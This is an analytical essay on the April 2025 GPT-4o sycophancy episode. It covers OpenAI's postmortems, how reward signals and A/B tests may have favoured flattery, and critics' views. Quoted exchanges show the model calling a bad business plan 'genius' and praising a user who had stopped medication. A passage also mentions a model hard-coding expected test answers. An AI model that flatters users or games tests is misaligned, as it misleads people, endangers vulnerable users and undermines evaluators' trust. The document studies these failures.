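# How far engagement metrics drove the 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy

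## The April 2025 update and three claims about its cause

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and revised it several times over the following year. In the spring of 2025 it was the default model in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version that praised users excessively, endorsed their bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and impulses. The company withdrew that version within days. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

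OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on a change in how it had trained the model and a gap in its testing. Critics, and later several newspaper reporters, pointed to engagement metrics, which are measures of product use, such as the number of people who come back each day. But the claim that engagement metrics drove the sycophancy can mean at least three things, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

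### The episode

OpenAI began releasing the April update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two postmortems. That Friday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The entry for that day in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better handling of memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a "more proactive" manner, but not user feedback in training.

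Complaints started almost at once. The first version of The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), dated 26 April, already reported Altman's concession that the model "glazes too much" (slang for laying on flattery). Late on Sunday 27 April, he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". The plural matters because the previous update was the March version, which users were about to get back.

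That same night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. It replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The developer and blogger Simon Willison published both versions. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported the old wording as a possible cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI later said that the phrase had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap, and Willison corrected his post.

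The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours, first for free users and then for paying users. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in a short postmortem on 29 April, and described the training change and the missing test in the longer one on 2 May. GPT-4o itself stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

Willison's favourite example of the sycophancy came from Reddit, where a user had asked ChatGPT for its opinion of a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and then "genius". VentureBeat (2025) reproduced an exchange in which an account that often criticises AI posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because they believed the family was making radio signals come through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."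 *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, by the BBC's Gerken, describes another user who claimed to have diverted a trolley to save a toaster at the cost of several animals. ChatGPT praised the user for prioritising "what mattered most to you in the moment".

People picked these screenshots because they were striking, and the radio-signals message was a test rather than a real patient's message. The screenshots show what the model could produce, but not how often it did so. OpenAI accepted the general description, so nobody seriously disputes that the April update was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

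### How OpenAI trains and tests an update

A language model begins by learning to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This pre-trained model can continue a passage but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training makes it one, and at OpenAI this has two steps. First, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

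The score is a reward signal. Developers normally use several at once, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights matter as much as the signals. Neither of OpenAI's postmortems gives the weights for the April update, but researchers at Meta have published some of their own. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a chatbot, all trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. A third reward, the predicted chance that a user would click a heart under the answer, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version. Adding a reward signal in this way can weaken an existing one whose weight hasn't changed. When the heart reward has a weight of 0.3, helpfulness still has its 0.7, but its share of the total weight falls from 70% to about 54%.

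OpenAI tests a candidate version in several ways before release. In an offline evaluation, it runs the model on a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers before any user sees the model. These evaluations are inexpensive and repeatable, but they find only the faults that somebody thought to score. In hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", the company's own experts talk with the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one.

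Among other things, it can compare the return rate, which is the share of users who come back within a set period. The period varies. Han and colleagues counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. A few months after the episode, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly" and cares less about time spent or clicks.

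### Approval, preference and engagement

OpenAI lists three things it looks at in an A/B test: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. These are different measurements, and much of the dispute over the April update comes from treating them as a single measure of whether users like the new model.

A thumbs-up records that a user approved of an answer. A side-by-side choice records which of two answers the user preferred, even if both were good or both were bad. Engagement is about behaviour over time, above all whether the user comes back. A user may approve of an answer and never return because the job is done, or may return every day to a tool that irritates them because their work depends on it.

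*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to keep the measurements separate. In the study, 530 people talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which. They first chose between opening answers, then talked to each model for as long as they liked, and afterwards rated and ranked all four. The researchers recorded the choices, the ratings and the attention each model got as separate data.

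In practice, the measurements tend to move together. Han and colleagues found that among new users of Meta's chatbot, a thumbs-up ratio 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 5% higher odds of being retained. This link is modest. If half of one group comes back, 5% higher odds would mean that about 51% of another group does. The researchers controlled for factors such as how many prompts people sent on their first day, but the result is still a correlation between users, so training a model to collect more thumbs-ups would not necessarily bring more people back.

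Clicks also have quirks of their own. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on training chatbots for engaging conversation, reports that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and to skip it when the model asks a useful clarifying question early on. A model trained on such clicks can learn to flatter even if no one involved has given a thought to return rates. (The same paper found, in a small study, that predicted thumbs-up clicks and predicted continuation of the chat both correlated highly with preference, so one should not overstate the separation either.)

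Early coverage already confused engagement with preference. In the *Fortune* article *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the sycophancy was likely a result of OpenAI trying to optimise for engagement. She then quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who guessed that users prefer flattering answers in side-by-side comparisons but come to hate flattery once it is everywhere. Piper's explanation is about preference, and if she was right, the comparisons that misled OpenAI might even have favoured answers that reduced long-run engagement.

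### What "engagement metrics drove it" can mean

**The training claim**, read strictly, is that OpenAI trained the model with a reward signal that goes up when people use the product more or come back to it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data does not qualify, because each rating records only whether a user approved of a single answer. The best evidence would be a list of the April update's reward signals and their weights. The next best would be a comparison with a version trained without the suspect signal.

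A strict version would also be technically awkward, because a return visit follows a whole conversation and it is hard to work out which of twenty answers led to it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that optimising directly for predicted long-term retention raised that prediction less than half as much as optimising for a mixture of behavioural signals did. Optimising for user agreement alone achieved 95% of the mixture's gain. These are predictions from a model of user behaviour, not observed returns. But if they are roughly right, a company that wanted more return visits would get more of them by rewarding agreement than by rewarding the visits directly.

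In an in-between case, OpenAI would have trained the model on approval but chosen that signal to increase retention. Han and colleagues chose the heart click as their reward partly because it correlated with retention. Only a record of why OpenAI added thumbs data could show whether it did so for the same reason. A later rise in usage would not be enough. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that training on one-click feedback both helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and increased daily active users, but that increase does not show that the training rewarded engagement.

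**The release claim** is that, after training, return rates or usage helped OpenAI decide which version to release, despite internal doubts. This could be true even if no engagement metric influenced the training. The claim's main source is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which also gives the internal names of the April update (HH) and the March version (GG).

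Testing whether engagement metrics drove the launch decision would require the A/B results broken down by measurement, notes of the decision, and testimony from people involved in it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists relevant open questions: what the approval process was, who authorised the release, and what threshold a version had to pass. Even with all of this evidence, if one version won on both user preference and return rate, the scores alone would not show which result decided the launch. One would need to know what OpenAI would have done if users had preferred the new version but come back no more often.

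**The company-goal claim**, which is broader and harder to test, is that growth targets shaped what OpenAI measured, tested and tolerated. This could be true even if nobody looked at a return rate on the day of the launch, because the targets could have determined months earlier which dashboards got built, which teams got staff, and whose objections could delay a release. Showing that OpenAI wanted more users isn't enough, since every consumer company does. The evidence would have to connect a target to a particular omission or overruled warning, for instance a proposal for a sycophancy test that was rejected in favor of product work. Documents from before April 2025 are directly relevant, while later ones are relevant only to the extent that the company's habits had stayed the same.

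A simpler alternative to all of these, and roughly OpenAI's own explanation, is that several training changes each looked good alone but together weakened the reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy down. On this account, the update was released because no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and a company that had never tracked whether users returned could have made the same mistake. One could check this explanation by retraining the model with each change removed in turn, or by running a sycophancy test on the April update to see whether it would have revealed the problem.

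These explanations are compatible. Suppose thumbs data tilted the model towards flattery, no offline evaluation caught it, good preference and return figures then outweighed the testers' doubts, and OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy because it put growth first. Then the release claim, the company-goal claim and OpenAI's explanation are all true, but the training claim, taken strictly, is false. If training also rewarded return visits, all four are true. The reward mix explains how the model became sycophantic, and the return rate, if it mattered in the way the Times reporters describe, explains why OpenAI shipped it anyway.

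## OpenAI's two postmortems

OpenAI and its staff gave three different explanations for the sycophancy in less than a week. The first came from Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at the company. The day after OpenAI changed the system prompt, he wrote on X that the company had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes his remark beside the old and new wording of the prompt.

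If McLaughlin had been right, the fault would have lain in a few sentences of instructions, and there would be little reason to ask how OpenAI trained the model. But OpenAI soon ruled out the suspect phrase as the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. (In July, Georgetown Law still quoted McLaughlin's remark without the correction.)

The other two explanations are OpenAI's postmortems of 29 April and 2 May. Unlike outside critics, OpenAI had access to the reward signals and test results, but it also had customers to reassure. Its embarrassing admissions are therefore probably true, though readers can't infer much from what it left out.

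### The short account of 29 April

OpenAI had wanted to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. In the short postmortem, it diagnosed what went wrong in two sentences. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

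The only kind of "short-term feedback" that OpenAI named was thumbs data, which it described as a routine ingredient. It teaches its models to apply the Model Spec, its public document on how they should behave, partly by "incorporating user signals". It did not explain whether thumbs data served as a reward signal, a way of choosing training examples, or something else. "Short-term feedback" could also include engagement metrics such as next-day return rates, but the wording gives no evidence that it does.

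The proposed remedy is just as open. OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". How would one measure that? One could survey people months later, or ask them to rate an old conversation again now that they know how the advice turned out. Or one could simply check whether they still use the product, which is a return rate. So the remedy for too much short-term feedback might have brought OpenAI closer to engagement metrics. (Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called long-term retention "a sign of value" in the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025).)

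Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, answered questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback. According to the fullest report of the session, VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), Jang said the sycophancy was unintentional. She explained that attempts to make a model more usable can lead to excessive praise, especially if the team puts too much weight on short-term feedback such as thumbs-up clicks, which she acknowledged as a mistake. Will Depue, another member of staff, also blamed short-term feedback in a post on X.

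Jang's most quoted remark, "We didn't bake in enough nuance", shouldn't count as a separate admission about thumbs data, because two sources interpreted it differently. VentureBeat connected it with earlier efforts to reduce hallucinations, which had produced models that hedged excessively. Georgetown Law connected it with OpenAI's use of user feedback, and only this reading concerns thumbs data.

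TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* reproduced a reply in which she wrote that one aim was a default personality that "might be palatable for all users to begin with". She added that this was not feasible, but that the team had to get somewhere. She also said that some people had liked the recent GPT-4o's outgoing, emoji-heavy manner, for instance when brainstorming, while others found it cringeworthy. Such differences are a problem for any test that averages over users, because a new version can win on average if many people mildly prefer it, even if it does serious harm to a few.

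### How the long account explains the training

In the longer postmortem, OpenAI gave a more specific explanation than "short-term feedback". It had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch. For each one, it tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into a single model, and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

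One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

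An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give either a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary reward scores the candid reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. The thumbs reward scores them 0.50 and 0.80. If the thumbs reward has weight *w* and the primary reward has the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- candid reply: 0.80(1 − *w*) + 0.50*w* = 0.80 − 0.30*w*
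- flattering reply: 0.60(1 − *w*) + 0.80*w* = 0.60 + 0.20*w*

The two are equal when 0.50*w* = 0.20, so the flattering reply wins once *w* exceeds 0.4.

| Weight on thumbs data | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

As with the heart reward at Meta, only the primary reward's share of the total changes.

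Two changes can each look harmless alone and still do damage together. Using the same invented numbers, suppose OpenAI tries only a thumbs weight of 0.3. The candid reply still scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66. Now suppose it instead tries only a memory change that lets the model work personal details into its flattery. If the primary reward scores those details as relevance, the flattering reply might get 0.70 instead of 0.60, which is still below the candid reply's 0.80. But with both changes, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.73 to 0.71. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this, and testing the combined model would have revealed it only if one of the tests measured flattery.

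In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the machine-learning researcher Lambert (2025) guessed at the missing technical detail. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so Lambert thought OpenAI had probably trained a separate model to predict users' ratings. He thought this predictor had proved too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, but the point helps explain how even a modest weight on this reward could matter, since a model will learn to flatter first if flattery is easier to learn than accuracy.

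OpenAI hedged nearly every step of this explanation. It called the explanation an "early assessment", wrote that each change "may have played a part", and used "we believe" and "likely" for the effect of user feedback. The hedging was appropriate because OpenAI published the postmortem a week after the update, while it was still investigating. It described no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs reward, so its account of the cause is an informed judgement.

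It is also unclear how new the thumbs reward was. On 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs data as something it normally used to shape its models. On 2 May, it described an "additional" reward that the update had introduced. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first such use of data OpenAI had been collecting for years. In August 2024, OpenAI had mentioned experiments with "new research methods based on user feedback" in its release notes. In July 2025, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, described training for more thumbs-ups as if it were ordinary practice. He told the OpenAI Podcast that "stuff like that, if balanced incorrectly", can make a model more sycophantic.

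The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had already used thumbs data in some other way and made it a separate reward signal in April. But "additional" could also mean that OpenAI already had rewards based on user feedback and added another.

Both postmortems blame the sycophancy on one update, whereas Altman, in the post that Fortune quoted, had blamed more than one. If he was right, something had been pushing the model towards flattery before April. A reward that OpenAI first used in the April update could explain why that update was worse than the March version, but not why the March version was already too flattering.

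### How the update passed review

In the long postmortem, OpenAI also explains why its checks didn't stop the update. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, though more to track progress than to block a launch.

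None of these checks covered sycophancy. Praising an ordinary user's bad business plan involves neither malicious use nor a wrong answer on a mathematics test. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and its researchers were working on related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance. The Model Spec also told the assistant, in a passage that Georgetown Law quoted, to behave like a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise".

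In hands-on testing, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But the A/B test seemed to show that the small group of users with the new version liked it.

OpenAI said it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

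The most important admission in either postmortem is that OpenAI released the model because users liked it, even though some of its own experts had noticed a possible problem. OpenAI hedged its account of the training but not its account of this decision, which it knew about directly. The admission also made the company look worse than if it had said only that it lacked a test, since readers could then have concluded that nobody had noticed a problem.

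OpenAI had already used this reasoning eight months before the April update. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that it had found, "through experiment results and qualitative feedback", a version that they "tend to prefer", but admitted that it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed. The April release can therefore be explained without any unusual commercial pressure. The habit of releasing models because users prefer them could also be a sign of what the company valued, which would be closer to the company-goal claim.

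The A/B test had a further weakness, which OpenAI did not discuss. Thumbs data were both a reward signal in training and one of the measures in the test. If training had taught the model to collect thumbs-ups, then a good thumbs score in the test would show that the training had worked, and very little else. It couldn't serve as an independent check on whether the training had aimed at the right thing. (Side-by-side preferences would be somewhat more independent, but they too might favour flattery.)

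The test also measured "usage patterns". OpenAI listed these among its A/B metrics but did not define them, report whether they rose or fell, or say how much they counted in the decision. When it wrote that users "liked" the model, it may have been summarising only the thumbs data and the side-by-side choices. "Positive signals from the users" might equally have included more frequent visits. Two days later, Lambert paraphrased the list and wrote that the A/B tests measured "engagement time", which OpenAI had not said. "Usage patterns" could mean time spent, but it could just as well mean the number of messages or the share of users who came back the next day. The New York Times reporters later addressed this gap by reporting on return rates, relying on current and former employees.

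OpenAI kept monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback" for two days after the launch. By Sunday, it wrote, the model clearly wasn't meeting its expectations. It didn't say which signals led it to that conclusion. Chen told the OpenAI Podcast that only a small fraction of power users had flagged the problem and that most people hadn't noticed it. If that is right, the averages may have looked good throughout, and a larger or longer A/B test with the same metrics might not have caught the sycophancy either.

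### The promised changes

In the long postmortem, OpenAI promised to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it;
- block launches on the strength of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when the A/B results look good;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
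- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests in general;
- test more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec;
- let some users try certain updates in an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

In the short postmortem, OpenAI had already promised changes to training and system prompts, a choice of default personalities, and ways for users to give real-time feedback. Jang added that OpenAI was building finer measures of sycophancy, and that future models would have to distinguish supportive comments from uncritical agreement.

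OpenAI's promise to block launches despite good A/B results bears most directly on what went wrong in April. The rule would have applied to the conflict OpenAI faced, but someone would still have had to decide how serious a vague impression was. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and proposes letting the expert testers veto a release.

OpenAI's reforms put more checks around user signals but didn't remove any of those signals from training or testing. OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, as Mowshowitz also noted. It also didn't promise to give usage patterns less weight, or none, in A/B tests.

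Outsiders can verify little of this. In July Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Anyone can check the release notes, however. In June 2025, OpenAI listed "Known Limitations" for an update to its voice mode, including small losses of audio quality. But its entries for two changes to the style of GPT-5.2 Instant, which describe a more conversational model in January 2026 and a more measured one in February, name no limitations, even though subtle personality changes like these prompted the promise.

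### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI didn't disclose how it weighted the reward signals or what the primary reward measured. Without these details, nobody outside the company can tell whether thumbs data were a large part of what it trained for or a small part that happened to change the outcome. OpenAI also gave no figures from the A/B test. The decision to overrule the testers would look careless if users had preferred the new model only narrowly, and easier to understand if the margin was very large. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its account of that decision, so it isn't clear who made it, or whether that person worked in research, safety or product.

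Neither postmortem mentions return rates, but the omission is poor evidence about their role in the launch. OpenAI would have had a motive to obscure this with a vague phrase like "usage patterns" if return visits had decided the launch, and no reason to discuss them if they had played no part.

OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the training claim in its postmortems. It mentioned no reward for use or return visits, but it left its list of reward considerations open with "and so on", and its list of the April changes open with "among others". When it explained the sycophancy, it chose thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as its example, which is some evidence against the claim. Its reason for using that data, that a thumbs-down usually marks a failure, also concerns the quality of answers, not retention. This evidence is weak, though, because a company that had rewarded return visits might well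 have preferred to talk about thumbs data.

OpenAI admitted about half of the release claim, confirming that there were internal doubts and that favourable user signals outweighed them. It left open whether those signals included return rates or other usage data and, if so, whether the decision would have been different without the usage data. The conflict between testers and metrics is no longer in dispute, but establishing the rest of the claim requires evidence on those two points.

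The postmortems don't address the claim about company goals. OpenAI admitted the omissions that the claim is supposed to explain, but presented them as oversights. It said its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of recognised safety risks, and that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice hadn't been "a primary focus". They may have been oversights, but somebody chose the focus, and OpenAI did not explain why its research on emotional reliance had not yet reached the deployment process.

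Staff remarks on launch day add little. According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), McLaughlin called the new model "super engaging", but people also say that of novels and lectures, so the remark is not evidence about a metric. He also said that OpenAI had never shipped an update to the main GPT-4o line faster. The release notes at least show updates coming faster that spring, with 29 days between the March version and the April update, compared with 57 days between the January and March versions. The short interval might reflect commercial hurry or better tools, and OpenAI did not mention the schedule in either postmortem.

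## Criticism from outside experts and former staff

Within days of the rollback, former OpenAI staff and outside researchers were arguing over what the postmortems meant. Anyone can judge their arguments about how training goes wrong, wherever they worked, but claims about what OpenAI did in April 2025 need a witness. Of the former employees who have criticised the company over the sycophancy, only Zoë Hitzig is known to have been working there at the time.

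### What user feedback teaches a model

Emmett Shear became chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023, after the board fired Altman. He held the post for only 72 hours, according to VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy*, so he did not see the April 2025 update from inside. His argument is about the training method.

Shear started from the two steps of post-training, imitation and reinforcement learning. Imitation fails when a model copies the surface of good answers without regard to what they achieve, and reinforcement learning fails when the model finds an easy route to a high score. Shear thought no developer could set the balance between the two permanently, because different situations need different amounts of each. Developers will therefore sometimes overdo the reinforcement learning, he argued, and the model will exploit whatever reward it had.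 If the reward came from mathematics problems, the model may cheat its way to answers that don't hold up, which Shear didn't mind, but if it came from "user metrics", he wrote, the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS".

The sycophancy could have arisen without greed on OpenAI's part. The company could have added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data purely to learn where its answers were failing and still have ended up with flattery. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was notorious that spring for writing code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers, even though no user's approval was at stake. This also suggests that Shear was too relaxed about cheating on tests.

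Shear went further, saying that training on user feedback would inevitably cause more such incidents. That seems too strong, since a reward with a small enough weight may change the model very little. His phrase "user metrics" covers both thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and return visits. Even if he is right that training on either is dangerous, that is no reason to think OpenAI trained on return visits.

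Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead OpenAI's early work on training models from human feedback, left the company before the long postmortem came out. He expressed some surprise that OpenAI had apparently used thumbs data as a reward for the first time. He praised the company for publishing the details, but he considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

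Lowe singled out the thumbs-up, and Lambert had a similar worry. It is easy to understand why frustrated people click thumbs-down, but Lambert had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. Dropping the thumbs-up signal and keeping the thumbs-down would only partly help, because people can also be frustrated by an accurate answer they didn't want to hear.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in August 2024, said in a remark that Lambert quoted that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A hired rater who compares two replies to a stranger's business plan has no pride invested in the plan, but the person who wrote it does. Users judge answers to their own prompts whenever they click thumbs up or down, or choose between side-by-side replies in an A/B test. If Schulman is right, the same bias affected both the training of the April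 update and its A/B test.

Using strangers as raters would reduce this bias but not remove it. Georgetown Law cites Anthropic research from 2023 in which models of human preference often scored a convincing sycophantic answer higher than an accurate one.

### The missing test and the overruled testers

Steven Adler was less concerned with the reward than with the checks that should have caught its effects. The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* recounts that he worked on product safety at OpenAI, including the deployment of GPT-4, then on dangerous-capability evaluations, on ways to prove that an online user is a person, and finally on the company's readiness for much more capable AI. He knew how OpenAI tested models, but he left in November 2024, five months before the update, and couldn't have seen the tests for it.

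The day before the rollback, Adler told Goldman it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's Model Spec had a section against sycophancy. When the long postmortem appeared, Adler welcomed OpenAI's plain admission that it had not evaluated the model for sycophancy, and hoped the company would now have evaluations for every goal in the Spec.

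Zvi Mowshowitz made the same demand but thought it didn't go far enough. In his view, OpenAI habitually tested for particular faults it had already thought of, so it would miss the next new one too. He wanted the company to list other ways a model might soon go wrong and write tests for those as well.

He was harsher about the decision to overrule the testers. Hands-on testing is meant to find problems nobody has written a test for, so he thought a tester's unease should at least oblige the company to find the cause before launching, though OpenAI might then reasonably decide to launch anyway. This rule is more modest than the veto he also proposed, and it would have been enough in April if a few days of probing had shown that the behavior testers found "slightly off" was flattery.

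Lambert was more sympathetic to the people who made the decision. He estimated that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before the release, and nearly all of them looked good. Models often feel a little strange, it is hard to say why, and researchers are trained to trust what they can measure. (He still thought OpenAI had got it wrong, and quoted Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right.)

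How much OpenAI is to blame for ignoring the testers depends partly on their record. Ignoring them was an understandable mistake if they had objected to every earlier update and most of those had turned out fine, but reckless if they rarely objected. OpenAI did not mention their record in either postmortem.

### Would a sycophancy test have stopped the release?

OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy evaluation may not fully explain GPT-4o's behavior, but the company had the means to run one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and that some experts were astounded to learn OpenAI had none. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released a set of classifiers, programs that label chatbot messages, for instance by whether they validate the user's feelings. According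 to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, the company didn't commit to using them.

But a test would have stopped the April update only if the update had failed it and OpenAI had acted on the failure.

Adler (2025), in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy" but that this was "only part of the story". He wanted to know what the tests would have shown, and later ran some himself. The results would depend on the test, because sycophancy takes several forms. In Anthropic's 2022 questions, a user describes their background and views and then asks about politics, philosophy or AI research, and the test counts how often the model sides with them. A model could do reasonably well on these questions and still call a terrible business plan genius. The other public test set comes closer to measuring that kind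 of praise, since part of it checks whether a model gives kinder feedback on a piece of writing when the user says they like it.

Neither kind of test shows much about how a model behaves in a long conversation, or when it remembers the user. Lambert pointed out that to test memory properly, OpenAI would need invented users with their own histories, covering the range of normal use, and he thought this almost impossible to do completely. Some of the worst reports came from such conversations. Georgetown Law quotes a user who said that GPT-4o began insisting he was a divine messenger after an hour of conversation.

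The result of a flattery test would also have depended on the baseline. OpenAI would probably have compared the April update with the March version, which Altman's remarks suggest was already too flattering. A clearly excessive model might then have looked only somewhat worse. I would still expect a decent test to have caught the change, since ordinary users noticed it so quickly.

OpenAI might not have acted on a bad sycophancy score. The score would most naturally have joined those for hallucination and deception, which served mainly to track progress. It would then have been one poor result among many good ones, and OpenAI had just set aside an unwelcome result when users liked the model. Mowshowitz was stunned that worrying behaviour hadn't always been a reason to block a launch.

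A sycophancy test would have improved the odds of stopping the release, perhaps by a lot. The testers had only "subjective flags" to set against good results. A score would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling, and it would have identified the problem the testers were sensing. But the rules in April 2025 did not require OpenAI to stop the release.

OpenAI then changed those rules so that a model's behaviour could block a launch, which Mowshowitz accepted as at least a form of the veto he wanted. The change answers the objection for later releases but tends to confirm it for April, because the company wouldn't have needed a new rule if a bad score could already have blocked the launch.

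Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, doubted that more tests could be enough. Each new kind of feedback in training can disturb behaviour that had been fine, so the developer has to search the whole model again for new faults. People also find new uses for the model, and their idea of appropriate behaviour changes. She wasn't sure that even expert testers would judge a model's personality consistently, or that their judgements would track the real risk. She conceded that a harmful change of tone is harder to foresee than the harm from dangerous information.

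OpenAI could have caught the problem with a test for sycophancy, but the lack of one doesn't explain why training had made the model flatter people, or which favourable numbers OpenAI relied on when it decided to release the model.

### A slip or a systemic fault

John Pressman, who writes about language models, thought outsiders knew too little to say how serious the failure was. OpenAI might have been careless, or it might have taken every reasonable precaution, which he counted as the bad news because it would mean that reasonable precautions don't work. He couldn't tell from the postmortem whether the failure was a "deployment booboo" or a "five alarm fire", and he considered this ignorance a bigger problem than the sycophancy itself.

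Mowshowitz agreed about the training, where OpenAI had disclosed little, but not about the release. OpenAI had admitted that it didn't test for an obvious fault and then overruled the experts who noticed something off, and he thought that was enough to condemn the process. He seems right, because one can see that the procedure was weak without knowing the reward weights. But haste, overconfidence in data or a desire for growth could each explain a weak procedure, and the postmortem doesn't show which did.

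The Georgetown brief makes a case for a systemic fault. Its authors, Erie Meyer, Stephanie Nguyen, Laura Edelson and Jonathan Mayer, had all been senior technologists in US government agencies. They put the update at the end of a year of cuts and departures:

- In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. One of the team's leaders wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
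- In the following months, nearly half of the company's researchers on the safety of such advanced systems reportedly left.
- In February and April 2025 OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool and GPT-4.1 before publishing safety reports on them.
- On 10 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing.
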